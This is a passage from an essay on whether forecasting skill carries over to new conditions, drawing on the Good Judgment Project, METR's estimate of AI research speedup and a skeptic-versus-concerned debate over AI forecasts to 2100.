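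The objection goes too far if some skills carry over. Updating in proportion to the evidence and noticing when a trend has broken should be useful under any conditions. In the Good Judgment Project, people who forecast one region or kind of question well tended to do well on others. But the economists who forecast best in calm periods were often not the best in volatile ones, so these skills don't guarantee a good forecast when conditions change.

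Knowledge of causes can also carry over to new situations. Goldman notes that the scientists who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had no record of moon landings, but they had physics that other people had tested thoroughly, and it worked there too. AI forecasters have nothing as reliable as physics, but others can test some parts of their models early, such as how much AI speeds up research. Anyone who had predicted METR's November estimate of that speedup would have earned some trust about the next stage. The AI Futures Project's model had treated that estimate as very unlikely.

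The two sides disagree about how much carries over from one set of conditions to another. One skeptic in the institute's project said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", and skeptics generally relied on how slowly the world has changed in the past. Concerned participants thought such base rates were a poor guide to AI, and pointed out that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. People on either side can therefore protect their favourite forecaster by choosing a convenient discount for unlike conditions. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the discount before looking at the scores and reporting the result for a range of values, as with the 40% in Ana and Ben's case.

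Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much the side that does better on those questions should then be trusted about 2100.
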